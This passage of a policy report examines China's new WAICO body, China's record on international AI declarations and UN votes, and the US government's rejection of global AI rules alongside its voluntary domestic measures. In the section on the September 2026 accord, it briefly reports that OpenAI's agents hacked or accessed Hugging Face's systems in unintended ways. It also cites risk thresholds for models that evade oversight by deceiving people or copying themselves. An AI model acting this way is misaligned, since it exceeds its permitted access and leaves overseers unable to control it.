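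The text of the agreement has been hard to find. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, but the decision published in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) is a single sentence without the treaty attached. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia's Foreign Ministry has published the agreement, but its summary also doesn't mention voting, funding or inspection. The treaty could contain an inspection clause that every summary omits, but that seems unlikely because a promise to admit foreign inspectors would be its most newsworthy provision.

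Some of WAICO's working arrangements may not exist yet. The day after the signing, Russia's Foreign Ministry said it would keep helping to improve how the organisation works so that it reflects all its members' interests, according to Rambler's *Россия присоединилась к созданию новой мировой организации по искусственному интеллекту*. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a research institute in Bratislava, Veronika Blablová noted that little was known about WAICO's funding and operation.

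China was the first country to ratify the agreement establishing the organisation. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said this showed "sincere willingness and firm commitment", as quoted in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), and he still described the organisation as something China was setting up. Russia's government then accepted the agreement and told its Foreign Ministry to notify Beijing, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). China receives such notices because it is the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and records who has accepted it.

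It is unclear whether the treaty has taken effect. Klerk.ru says it enters into force on 26 November 2026, but gives the same date for the Russian resolution accepting it. The date is probably that of the resolution, since only two acceptances are known, and two would be very few to establish a 38-member organisation.

### Could WAICO check anything?

To oversee its members, WAICO would need the power to demand information, test models or inspect sites, and preferably a way to penalise members that break the rules. Its stated functions fall well short of this.

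**Capacity building** is the function officials stress most. Guo said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, so that all countries could share in AI's benefits. At the July conference, Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists AI cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and a Chinese weather-warning system, Mazu, for 30 countries. Training could improve oversight indirectly. For example, a Zambian official trained to test models could ask better questions before a hospital buys one. But Zambia, not WAICO, would have the authority to refuse the purchase, and that authority would not extend to a laboratory in Hangzhou.

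**Standards** are the closest WAICO comes to oversight. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards as a main function. If members agreed on how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, a future inspector could use that test. But the published accounts don't mention compliance audits or say what the standards would cover. WAICO could write tests for deception or rules about data formats, or copy China's domestic standards, which emphasise political content.

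**Interoperability**, which RCC also lists, means that systems from different suppliers work together. It would help a ministry combine a Chinese model with software it already owns, and would help Chinese companies sell to such ministries, but it involves no checking.

**Open-source cooperation** could both hinder and help oversight. An organisation that exists partly to spread open models would have a conflict of interest in judging whether a particular model is too dangerous to release. But anyone can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission, as the US government did when it ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers. WAICO could do the same if it hired the staff and bought the computing power. It would still have no access to companies' unreleased models, training records or data centres.

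RCC lists promoting "safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI solutions" among WAICO's goals. Xi warned about loss of control in the same speech that celebrated WAICO, so the subject may get some attention there. But the accounts of the agreement don't describe any procedure for reporting an accident or stopping a dangerous project. Kazakhstan's draft decision limited the organisation's work on safe development to civilian purposes. If the final agreement has the same limit, military AI is outside its scope.

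The available accounts don't mention penalties either. Even if WAICO could suspend a member, punishing China would be very hard because China proposed the organisation, hosts it and holds its treaty.

WAICO therefore looks like a forum with a training programme, and it may also become a standards body. It could become stronger, but its members would have to give it powers that they have not discussed, as far as anyone has reported.

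### Three readings of what it is for

On a visit to Shanghai, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the organisation. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called it a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2023. He also said that a handful of countries or companies couldn't govern AI, and that "Every nation needs a seat at the table." Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought WAICO could become a leading international institution.

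WAICO can be read as a step towards global governance. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) argues that governance is fragmented and lags behind the technology, that developing countries have far too little say in it, and that cooperation is urgent. The complaint about representation is fair, and WAICO does give its members some representation. But most of the world's governments and nearly all the leading developers outside China are not part of it.

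Guterres's words are also weaker support than they may seem. Xinhua, a state news agency, chose which of his remarks to print. He wants every nation to take part, but he may well mean through the UN, and WAICO is outside the UN system. Russia, one of WAICO's most important members, has said that WAICO should treat the UN as the central platform for discussing AI.

Critics think China will use WAICO to spread its influence. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, argues in the CEIAS collection that China is building parallel institutions around "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state should control its own digital space without much regard for international human rights law. He thinks WAICO can succeed without replacing existing bodies, by training officials, writing standards and building networks until Chinese practice seems normal and members can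 promote it in more influential forums. Serbia's membership especially worries him because it gives the organisation some European legitimacy.

This argument is plausible, but in August Caster himself called China's bid for leadership more aspirational than impactful. The argument also depends on the other members going along with Beijing, although they have their own aims. Grigorenko, for example, said that membership would help Russia promote its products and expertise in foreign markets. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", a guarded remark that falls short of an endorsement.

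Blablová offers a third reading, in which WAICO is mostly an "institutionalized container" for things China already does with individual countries. She thinks its vagueness fits the way Beijing has announced other initiatives in recent years. She still expects it to bring China more partners, steadier support for its positions at the UN and new openings for Chinese AI. In her view, Chinese norms may spread more through the models and infrastructure that countries adopt than through anything WAICO writes.

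In the same collection, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues that China wants open-weight models to become the global default, especially in poorer countries, where price matters more than small differences in benchmark scores. But companies can't charge much for a model that anyone can download. If she is right, WAICO could help Chinese models spread without earning their developers much money.

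Blablová's reading fits the evidence best so far. China could have pledged the training places, the regional centres and the weather system without a new organisation, and 5,000 training places over five years is only about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. Her reading is also compatible with Caster's, since small programmes can still win China goodwill.

In a collection written with colleagues, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society says he thinks those who see WAICO as a rival to the UN are right about China's intentions. But he points out that its programme closely matches what the UN wants to offer developing countries. He recommends that Western governments seek observer status and help with standards for testing models, because a boycott would leave China unopposed. This seems sensible, since observers would give up very little and would learn whether the standards work addresses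 dangerous capabilities. Blablová also thinks WAICO could improve safety if it encourages more rigorous testing of Chinese models.

Chinese experts are aware that Americans may see WAICO as a geopolitical instrument rather than a public good. The published outline of *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, includes a segment on this question and another on practical US-China cooperation within WAICO.

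### Leading an institution and submitting to one

WAICO is good evidence that China wants to lead an international AI institution and will put effort into one. Xi marked WAICO's founding with his first keynote in the conference's nine-year history, and China ratified the agreement less than four months after signing it. But ratification binds China only to the agreement's terms, and the known terms require little of a country that expects to host the organization and do most of the teaching.

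WAICO's lack of inspection powers is weaker evidence of what China would refuse. There is no public sign that any member asked for such powers or that Beijing turned them down. Even if China were open to inspection in principle, it would have had good reason to leave them out because the US is not a member. Chinese laboratories would have had to show their work to foreigners while OpenAI and Anthropic showed WAICO nothing. A government could reject that arrangement and still accept one in which both countries opened their laboratories.

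Some Chinese experts may want more than WAICO offers. Several of Graylin's contacts in Shanghai brought up, unprompted, an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and possibly linked to the UN. Graylin considered this the most concrete opening he found for multilateral cooperation. But people can support a common standard without agreeing that foreigners should enforce it.

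WAICO's first work programme may show whether the organisation is moving toward becoming an oversight body. A shared test for dangerous capabilities would be a modest start. It would be much stronger evidence if the Chinese government let experts from other member countries test an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek and publish the results.

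## Which other international AI bodies and declarations has China joined?

By early December 2026, China had accepted most of the international AI texts open to it and joined several bodies, including WAICO. None of these texts or bodies gives outsiders a right to examine a Chinese laboratory, so China's record, including its role in WAICO, is better evidence of its wish to take part in AI governance than of whether it would accept oversight.

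| Date | Text or body | China | United States | What it asks of those who accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Call to Action, military AI summit, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed | Voluntary national policies |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Cooperation on risks, with each country free to choose its approach |
| Mar 2024 | UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Joined consensus | Proposed it | Recommendations only |
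| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, leaders | Not at the meeting | Signed | Cooperation |
| May 2024 | Seoul statement, ministers | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Work towards shared risk thresholds |
| Jul 2024 | UN resolution on AI capacity building | Proposed it | Joined consensus | Help for developing countries, in no fixed amount |
| Sep 2024 | Blueprint for Action, military AI summit, Seoul | Declined | Endorsed | Voluntary principles |
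| Nov 2024 | Network of AI safety institutes | Not a member | Founding member | Shared research and test methods |
| Jan 2025, Feb 2026 | International AI Safety Report, advisory panel | Both editions | First edition only | An expert to comment on drafts |
| Feb 2025 | Paris statement | Signed | Declined | General priorities |
| Aug 2025 | UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | Joined consensus | Did not force a vote | Nothing from AI developers |
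| Dec 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | Abstained | Against | "Demands" human control, without legal force |
| Dec 2025 | UN resolution on military AI | Apparently in favour | Against | Informal talks in Geneva |
| Dec 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | Against | Further work towards negotiations |
| Feb 2026 | Pathways to Action, military AI summit, A Coruña | Declined | Declined | Voluntary practices |
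| Feb 2026 | Vote appointing the UN scientific panel | In favour | Against | Nothing |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Voluntary cooperation |
| Jul 2026 | UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | Took part | Took part at working level | Attendance |
| Nov 2026 | Two-year mandate on autonomous weapons | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Talks on an instrument that may or may not bind |
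| Nov 2026 | Russian draft UN resolution on AI governance | In favour | Objected | Support for the UN panel and Dialogue |

China declined or abstained on five of these 20 items, four of which concern weapons. It seems most willing to join general texts about civilian AI that are open to any country. Its preference for the United Nations explains part of this, but it also signed declarations at summits hosted by Britain, France and India. Two clear exceptions are the 2023 military document, which China endorsed although it came from outside the UN, and the Seoul ministers' statement, which China didn't sign although it was about civilian AI.

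### The summit declarations

The Bletchley Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Its signatories resolved to identify such risks together and to build their own policies, recognising that their approaches might differ. Signing it therefore required no change in domestic policy.

Governments issued two texts at the Seoul summit in May 2024, separate from the company pledges that Zhipu signed there. Ten countries and the European Union adopted the leaders' declaration at a video meeting that did not include China. China sent a delegation to the ministers' session the next day but did not sign the ministers' statement, which was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. In it, ministers said they would work on thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, such as when a model could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons,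 or could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself.

Beijing doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it stayed out. It may have been wary of thresholds that other governments could later use to judge Chinese models, or unwilling to sign a text that followed from a leaders' meeting it hadn't attended. It probably didn't dispute the dangers, since TC260 listed very similar ones in its first framework four months later.

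China signed the Paris AI summit's statement in February 2025, while the US and Britain refused. The statement was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable, and it covered catastrophic risk much less than the Bletchley Declaration did. China's signature and the American refusal are therefore weak evidence of how concerned either country is about extreme risks. A year later, China and the US both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, whose initiatives are voluntary.

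The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, has an advisory panel of experts nominated by governments. The nominees comment on drafts, but the report's writers decide what goes into it. China took part in both editions, while the US did not back the second.

### At the United Nations

The General Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations, so voting for one creates no legal duty. The United States proposed the first, in March 2024, and China News Service's *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议* reports that the Assembly adopted it by consensus. China's resolution followed in July. It asks the international community to help developing countries gain access to AI, and 140 states supported it, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). At that time, China and the United States could still accept each other's resolutions.

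On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting for governments and others (Digital Policy Alert, *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*, 2025).

The consensus broke down when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's 40 members in February 2026. The US asked for a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* lists China among the states in favour. China's representative then urged the panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue". Beijing gave up very little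 by voting in favour, because the panel imposes no requirements on Chinese developers. American opposition also allowed China to appear as the more cooperative power.

The panel has no investigative powers. It summarises and analyses existing research in an annual report. Its members serve in a personal capacity, as Guterres stressed in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, so a Chinese member's view doesn't commit Beijing. Chinese developers publish so little about dangerous capabilities that the panel, which relies on existing research, can't learn much about them.

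Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who chair the panel, presented its first report at the opening session of the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the report found that the software tasks AI agents can complete were doubling in length roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

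All 193 UN members had a seat at the Dialogue. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers collected beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. China's emphasis on capacity building is therefore normal for a government and doesn't by itself suggest that China takes safety less seriously than other states do. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 but so far has no mandate to continue after that.

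The same week in Geneva, CAICT, the Chinese institute that tests AI models, started an initiative at a neighbouring UN summit. It called on organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. Shared evaluation is closer to the work of an oversight body than anything the Dialogue did, but taking part is voluntary.

China and the US were further apart by the autumn. At the Security Council in September, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). In arguing for cooperation, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, also criticized American policy, accusing "some major powers" of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony.

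In late November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution that reaffirms the UN's central role in discussing AI, supports the panel and the Dialogue, and excludes military uses. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that China, India and Brazil voted for it. The vote was 79 to 57. Russian accounts report 42 abstentions, but EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47. The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

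This vote is a poor measure of which states support international governance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The European Union, which had welcomed the scientific panel in February, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions there had begun. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue.

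### The Initiative and the Action Plan

Two of China's own documents show its preferences most clearly. Xi announced the first, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) records that China submitted it to the UN within days. China released the second, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025.

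China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) rests on four political principles.

China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". This is the most direct Chinese endorsement of a global AI institution in either document. But China endorses only discussions, and doesn't specify whether the institution could inspect anything.

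Under the sovereignty clause, companies that supply AI abroad should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and nobody should use AI to interfere in another state's internal affairs or social system. The clause doesn't address inspectors, but a government that emphasizes sovereignty will probably want a narrow mandate for any inspector it admits.

Under the principle of equal rights to develop AI, every country may develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. An agreement that froze the current ranking, with the US ahead, would be hard to reconcile with this principle, while one that set the same safety limits for every country would fit better.

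China objects to "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. It also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", which in practice means American export controls.

The safety clauses are shorter, but they demand more than their place in the document suggests. They call on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. They call on governments to set up risk-based testing and work together against misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. The Initiative doesn't say who would review the systems, and it asks for consensus, a gradual approach and full respect for differences between countries' policies. Under a consensus rule, China or any other member could block an inspection.

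The Action Plan goes further on practical safety work. Concordia AI counts 13 proposals, including shared platforms for "mutually recognized AI safety testing", a global framework for sharing information about threats, and safety guidelines for open-source communities. The testing proposal comes closer to verification than anything else China has proposed. Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's test results, so the two would have to agree on what a test measures, and each would need a way to check that the other had run it honestly.

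The Plan's weakness is that nobody has to carry it out. China released it under the conference's name rather than as a central government document, and Concordia AI could not identify an agency responsible for implementing it. The Plan called for the early launch of the UN panel and Dialogue, and the Assembly set their terms a month later. But plans for both were already well advanced, so China deserves little of the credit.

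### Refusals on military AI

China has most consistently refused to join declarations about weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that China and the US both endorsed the 2023 document, only the US endorsed the 2024 one, and neither endorsed the one from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report published by Dawn, doesn't include China among the 2023 endorsers, but it treats the first two summits as one, so the RSIS account seems more reliable.

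The A Coruña document would have been easy to accept. Its text, published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *REAIM Pathways to Action*, "invites" states and others to test military AI systems, train the people who use them, keep records for later investigation and make sure that humans remain responsible. It lists loss of control among the risks. It also suggests exploring voluntary visits to one another's facilities, "where feasible and consistent with national security". These visits are the closest the document comes to inspection, and any signatory could decline one without breaking its commitments.

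Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 signed the declaration on the day. *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) later listed 45 signatories. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to some delegates, tension between the US and Europe had made countries hesitate. That may explain why some American allies held back, but not why China did, and Beijing seems to have given no public reason.

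The most likely explanation for China's refusal to endorse the A Coruña text is that China doesn't want commitments on military AI while its armed forces are still working out how to use the technology, though this is a guess based on its behaviour. China's nuclear arsenal is a poor explanation, because the text left out a recommendation that states make a binding agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and three nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and Pakistan, endorsed the text. China also can't have refused only because the US did, since in 2024 China declined a document that the US endorsed.

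The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored a UN resolution that took some of the summits' ideas to a wider group of states. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the vote of 1 December 2025 as 167 to 5, with five abstentions. The US voted against. China is not listed as opposing or abstaining, so it almost certainly voted in favour. China may therefore find it easier to discuss military AI at the UN than at a summit run by two American allies. But the resolution was also easier to support because it only arranged informal talks.

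On the same day, China abstained on a resolution about AI in the command and communication systems of nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the US was again among the opponents. The resolution demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). RSIS (2026) lists India and Pakistan among the other abstainers. Every nuclear-armed state either abstained or voted against, and RSIS attributes this to their unwillingness to let others set conditions on their arsenals. China had already accepted a narrower form of the principle in a 2024 statement with the US, so it probably did not abstain out of opposition to human control.

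China also abstained that day on a resolution about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The resolution passed by 164 to 6, with seven abstentions. China has said for years that it favours a ban on some of these weapons, but in a 2022 working paper it defined the unacceptable ones narrowly, for example as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. Few systems that a military would want to buy would fit that definition.

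The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including China, discussed autonomous weapons again in Geneva in November 2026. They agreed to spend two years preparing an instrument on these weapons but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so China could have blocked the mandate but didn't. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the US, Russia and Israel as the main opponents of binding rules. China may have been more flexible than they were, or it may have kept quiet because others were already blocking binding rules.

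These refusals are a reason to expect that any AI oversight body China joins would have to exclude military systems. They are weaker evidence about whether China would accept oversight of its civilian laboratories, because most states guard their weapons programmes more closely than their companies, and because the US has also refused or opposed most of the same military texts since 2025.

### Where China was not invited

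Other governments chose to leave China out of some AI meetings and agreements. On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on plans to test new models before release. China had signed the summit's declaration the day before but was not in that group. It was also not part of the leaders' meeting in Seoul.

The international network of AI safety institutes grew out of that Seoul meeting and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the US. They exchange research and try out common ways of testing models, but the network can't compel a member to test anything or publish the results. CnAISDA was set up three months later, and there is no public sign that the members have asked it to join.

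The G7, a group of wealthy democracies, has also dealt with AI without China. France invited the leaders of India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt to the June 2026 summit, along with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral. Tanner and colleagues name no Chinese company among the guests. They also describe Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI, which had 24 signatories by the end of June. China is not one of them, and Chinese officials could reasonably call it an exclusive group.

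The safety institutes' network is different because its purpose is to understand dangerous models, some of which may be Chinese. Its members may have good reason to be cautious, since test methods can reveal how to attack a model as well as how to protect it. But they could invite CnAISDA to one joint exercise on an open-weight model. If China refused, that would be much better evidence that it is unwilling to take part than its current absence is.

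## How does the US government's position compare?

Under Donald Trump the US government has rejected international regulation of AI, while at home it has gradually accepted that some AI models are dangerous. At the United Nations in September 2025, his science adviser dismissed "so-called existential risk". A year later Trump signed an accord in which AI companies promised to stop their models from hacking into systems in ways nobody intended. His administration's opposition to global rules hardly changed during that year, and he repeated it in China in November 2026.

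### From Biden to the Action Plan

The Biden administration treated international cooperation as part of AI safety. Biden instructed the government to lead the development of safe AI and to foster global AI governance, according to *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. Under Biden, the US also signed the Bletchley Declaration, proposed the first UN resolution on AI and helped found the network of AI safety institutes.

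Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, according to Mondaq (2026), a legal news site. In June 2026, he replaced an earlier memorandum. Tanner and colleagues report that the new one orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company that refuses some military uses on safety grounds could therefore lose federal business.

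The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 set the direction for AI policy in Trump's second term. Its title begins "Winning the Race", and its opening statement (reproduced on Chiang's personal website) calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. According to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), Trump issued three orders with the plan, on faster construction of data centres, ideological neutrality in the models that agencies buy, and exports of complete American AI systems. Skadden's summary, *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), presents security mainly as a matter of keeping American technology from foreign adversaries through export controls and intellectual property protection. TC260, by contrast, lists such export controls among the dangers of AI.

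### Two speeches at the United Nations

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that AI could be a huge threat without proper attention, according to UNN's *Trump called on all countries to stop developing biological weapons*. He also said the US would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, with a new AI system for verification that "everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised the convention's members to spend less time analysing the details and more using the unexpected political opening.

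The proposed system would use AI to check for biological weapons and would not check AI itself. It still surprised specialists, because Washington had opposed verification mechanisms for the convention for more than two decades, as The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025) points out. The article's title suggests that its author expected little to come of the proposal.

The next day Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told the Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* concluded that he had ruled out any international oversight. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Kratsios argued that excessive regulation encourages centralisation,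 stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He grouped existential risk with social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations that endanger progress. But he accepted that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and destabilise relations between states.

China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke just before Kratsios. Ma said that AI must remain under human control, and asked the Council to pay attention to its misuse by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks. He also wanted the UN to have the central role in AI governance. He sounded more worried about AI than Kratsios did, but he too complained about the other side, attacking "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American technology controls.

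Axios (2025) pointed out that the American position could leave the US outside any global agreement on how to deal with disasters caused by AI. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said that the US "totally" rejected global governance of AI and that the administration had now said so many times (Space Daily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The US still endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which contains only voluntary initiatives. It seems to object more to international authority over AI than to signing international texts.

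### The June 2026 order

Mondaq attributes a change in US domestic policy to two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own and at scale. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gives the government a way to examine such models before release.

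Under the order, officials develop a classified test of how good a model is at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government then choose those partners together, so that organisations such as critical infrastructure operators can prepare their defences.

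All of this is voluntary. Trump's order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days of access. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. The government therefore gave up most of the time it had wanted, even though companies could decline to take part.

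Tanner and colleagues also found no stated purpose for the 30 days of access beyond identifying which models are covered. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has separate agreements to evaluate models before release, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new programme would use CAISI's work or run alongside it.

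The order is also narrow. It covers cyberattacks but does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not necessarily qualify as a covered frontier model.

### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

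The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) during training and use. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, including a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

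That promise is the closest the Trump administration has come to naming loss of control in a formal document. It describes what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face two months earlier. TC260 had described the same kind of behaviour in more detail two weeks before the accord.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, although the companies will meet to work out standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That was a fair summary in September, but the signatories also accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law later.

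Like the safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, the accord depends on companies keeping their word. The American accord is stronger on paper because it calls for an outside audit and gives the board a role. Its value will depend on how independent the auditors are and whether anyone outside the company sees their findings.

### Trump in Shenzhen

Trump restated the international side of his AI policy on 19 November 2026 at the APEC summit, which Xi hosted in Shenzhen. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. He then said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as quoted in News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

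At the same summit, Xi asked the US to coordinate with China on preventing AI security risks and keeping the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) cites the Chinese Foreign Ministry for this. The ministry also said Trump called for cooperation with China on "super intelligence." Trump seems to see no conflict between working with Xi and rejecting global AI rules.

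He also works with other governments. Four days before the speech, the US and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes it as a framework for protecting sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains. Tanner and colleagues report that 34 countries had joined the US in June in a statement supporting AI-driven growth. The US chose the partners and the subject both times, and neither text appears to restrict what American developers build.

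### Can a government fear AI and still reject global rules?

American officials now accept that some models could do severe harm. They test models, and in September 2026 they opened an AI dialogue with Beijing. Their opposition to international rules is consistent with this, because a government can believe that a danger is real and still doubt that an international body would manage it well. Kratsios's argument about tyranny is an example of such doubt. A body with the power to control AI everywhere would be a very tempting target for capture, and many of the states that would help run it are not democracies.

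The US also has more to lose from common limits than any other country. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel found the US has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. Any cap on computing power would therefore restrict American companies first. Kratsios didn't make this argument at the UN, but it fits the Action Plan's aim of dominance.

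The weakness of the American position is that the June order and the accord rely on developers' cooperation, and not every developer of dangerous models cooperates with the White House. None of the accord's signatories is Chinese. CAISI can test a Chinese model, as it did with Kimi K3, but it can't ask Moonshot to wait 30 days or to hire an auditor. This matters less while American models are clearly the most capable, but if Chinese open-weight models reach the level of Mythos, the US would have no agreed way to influence a release that could threaten its hospitals and banks.

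### Congress, the states and the companies

The White House does not speak for everyone in the US. In 2025 the Senate rejected Republican lawmakers' attempt to ban state regulation of AI for ten years, Common Dreams reports. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a Great American AI Act. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece published by the Geneva security institute GCSP, reports that the draft would single out the most powerful systems by the computation used to train them. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes what appears to be the same draft as a federal framework that would temporarily override some state AI laws. The bill was a discussion draft, so it created no legal duties.

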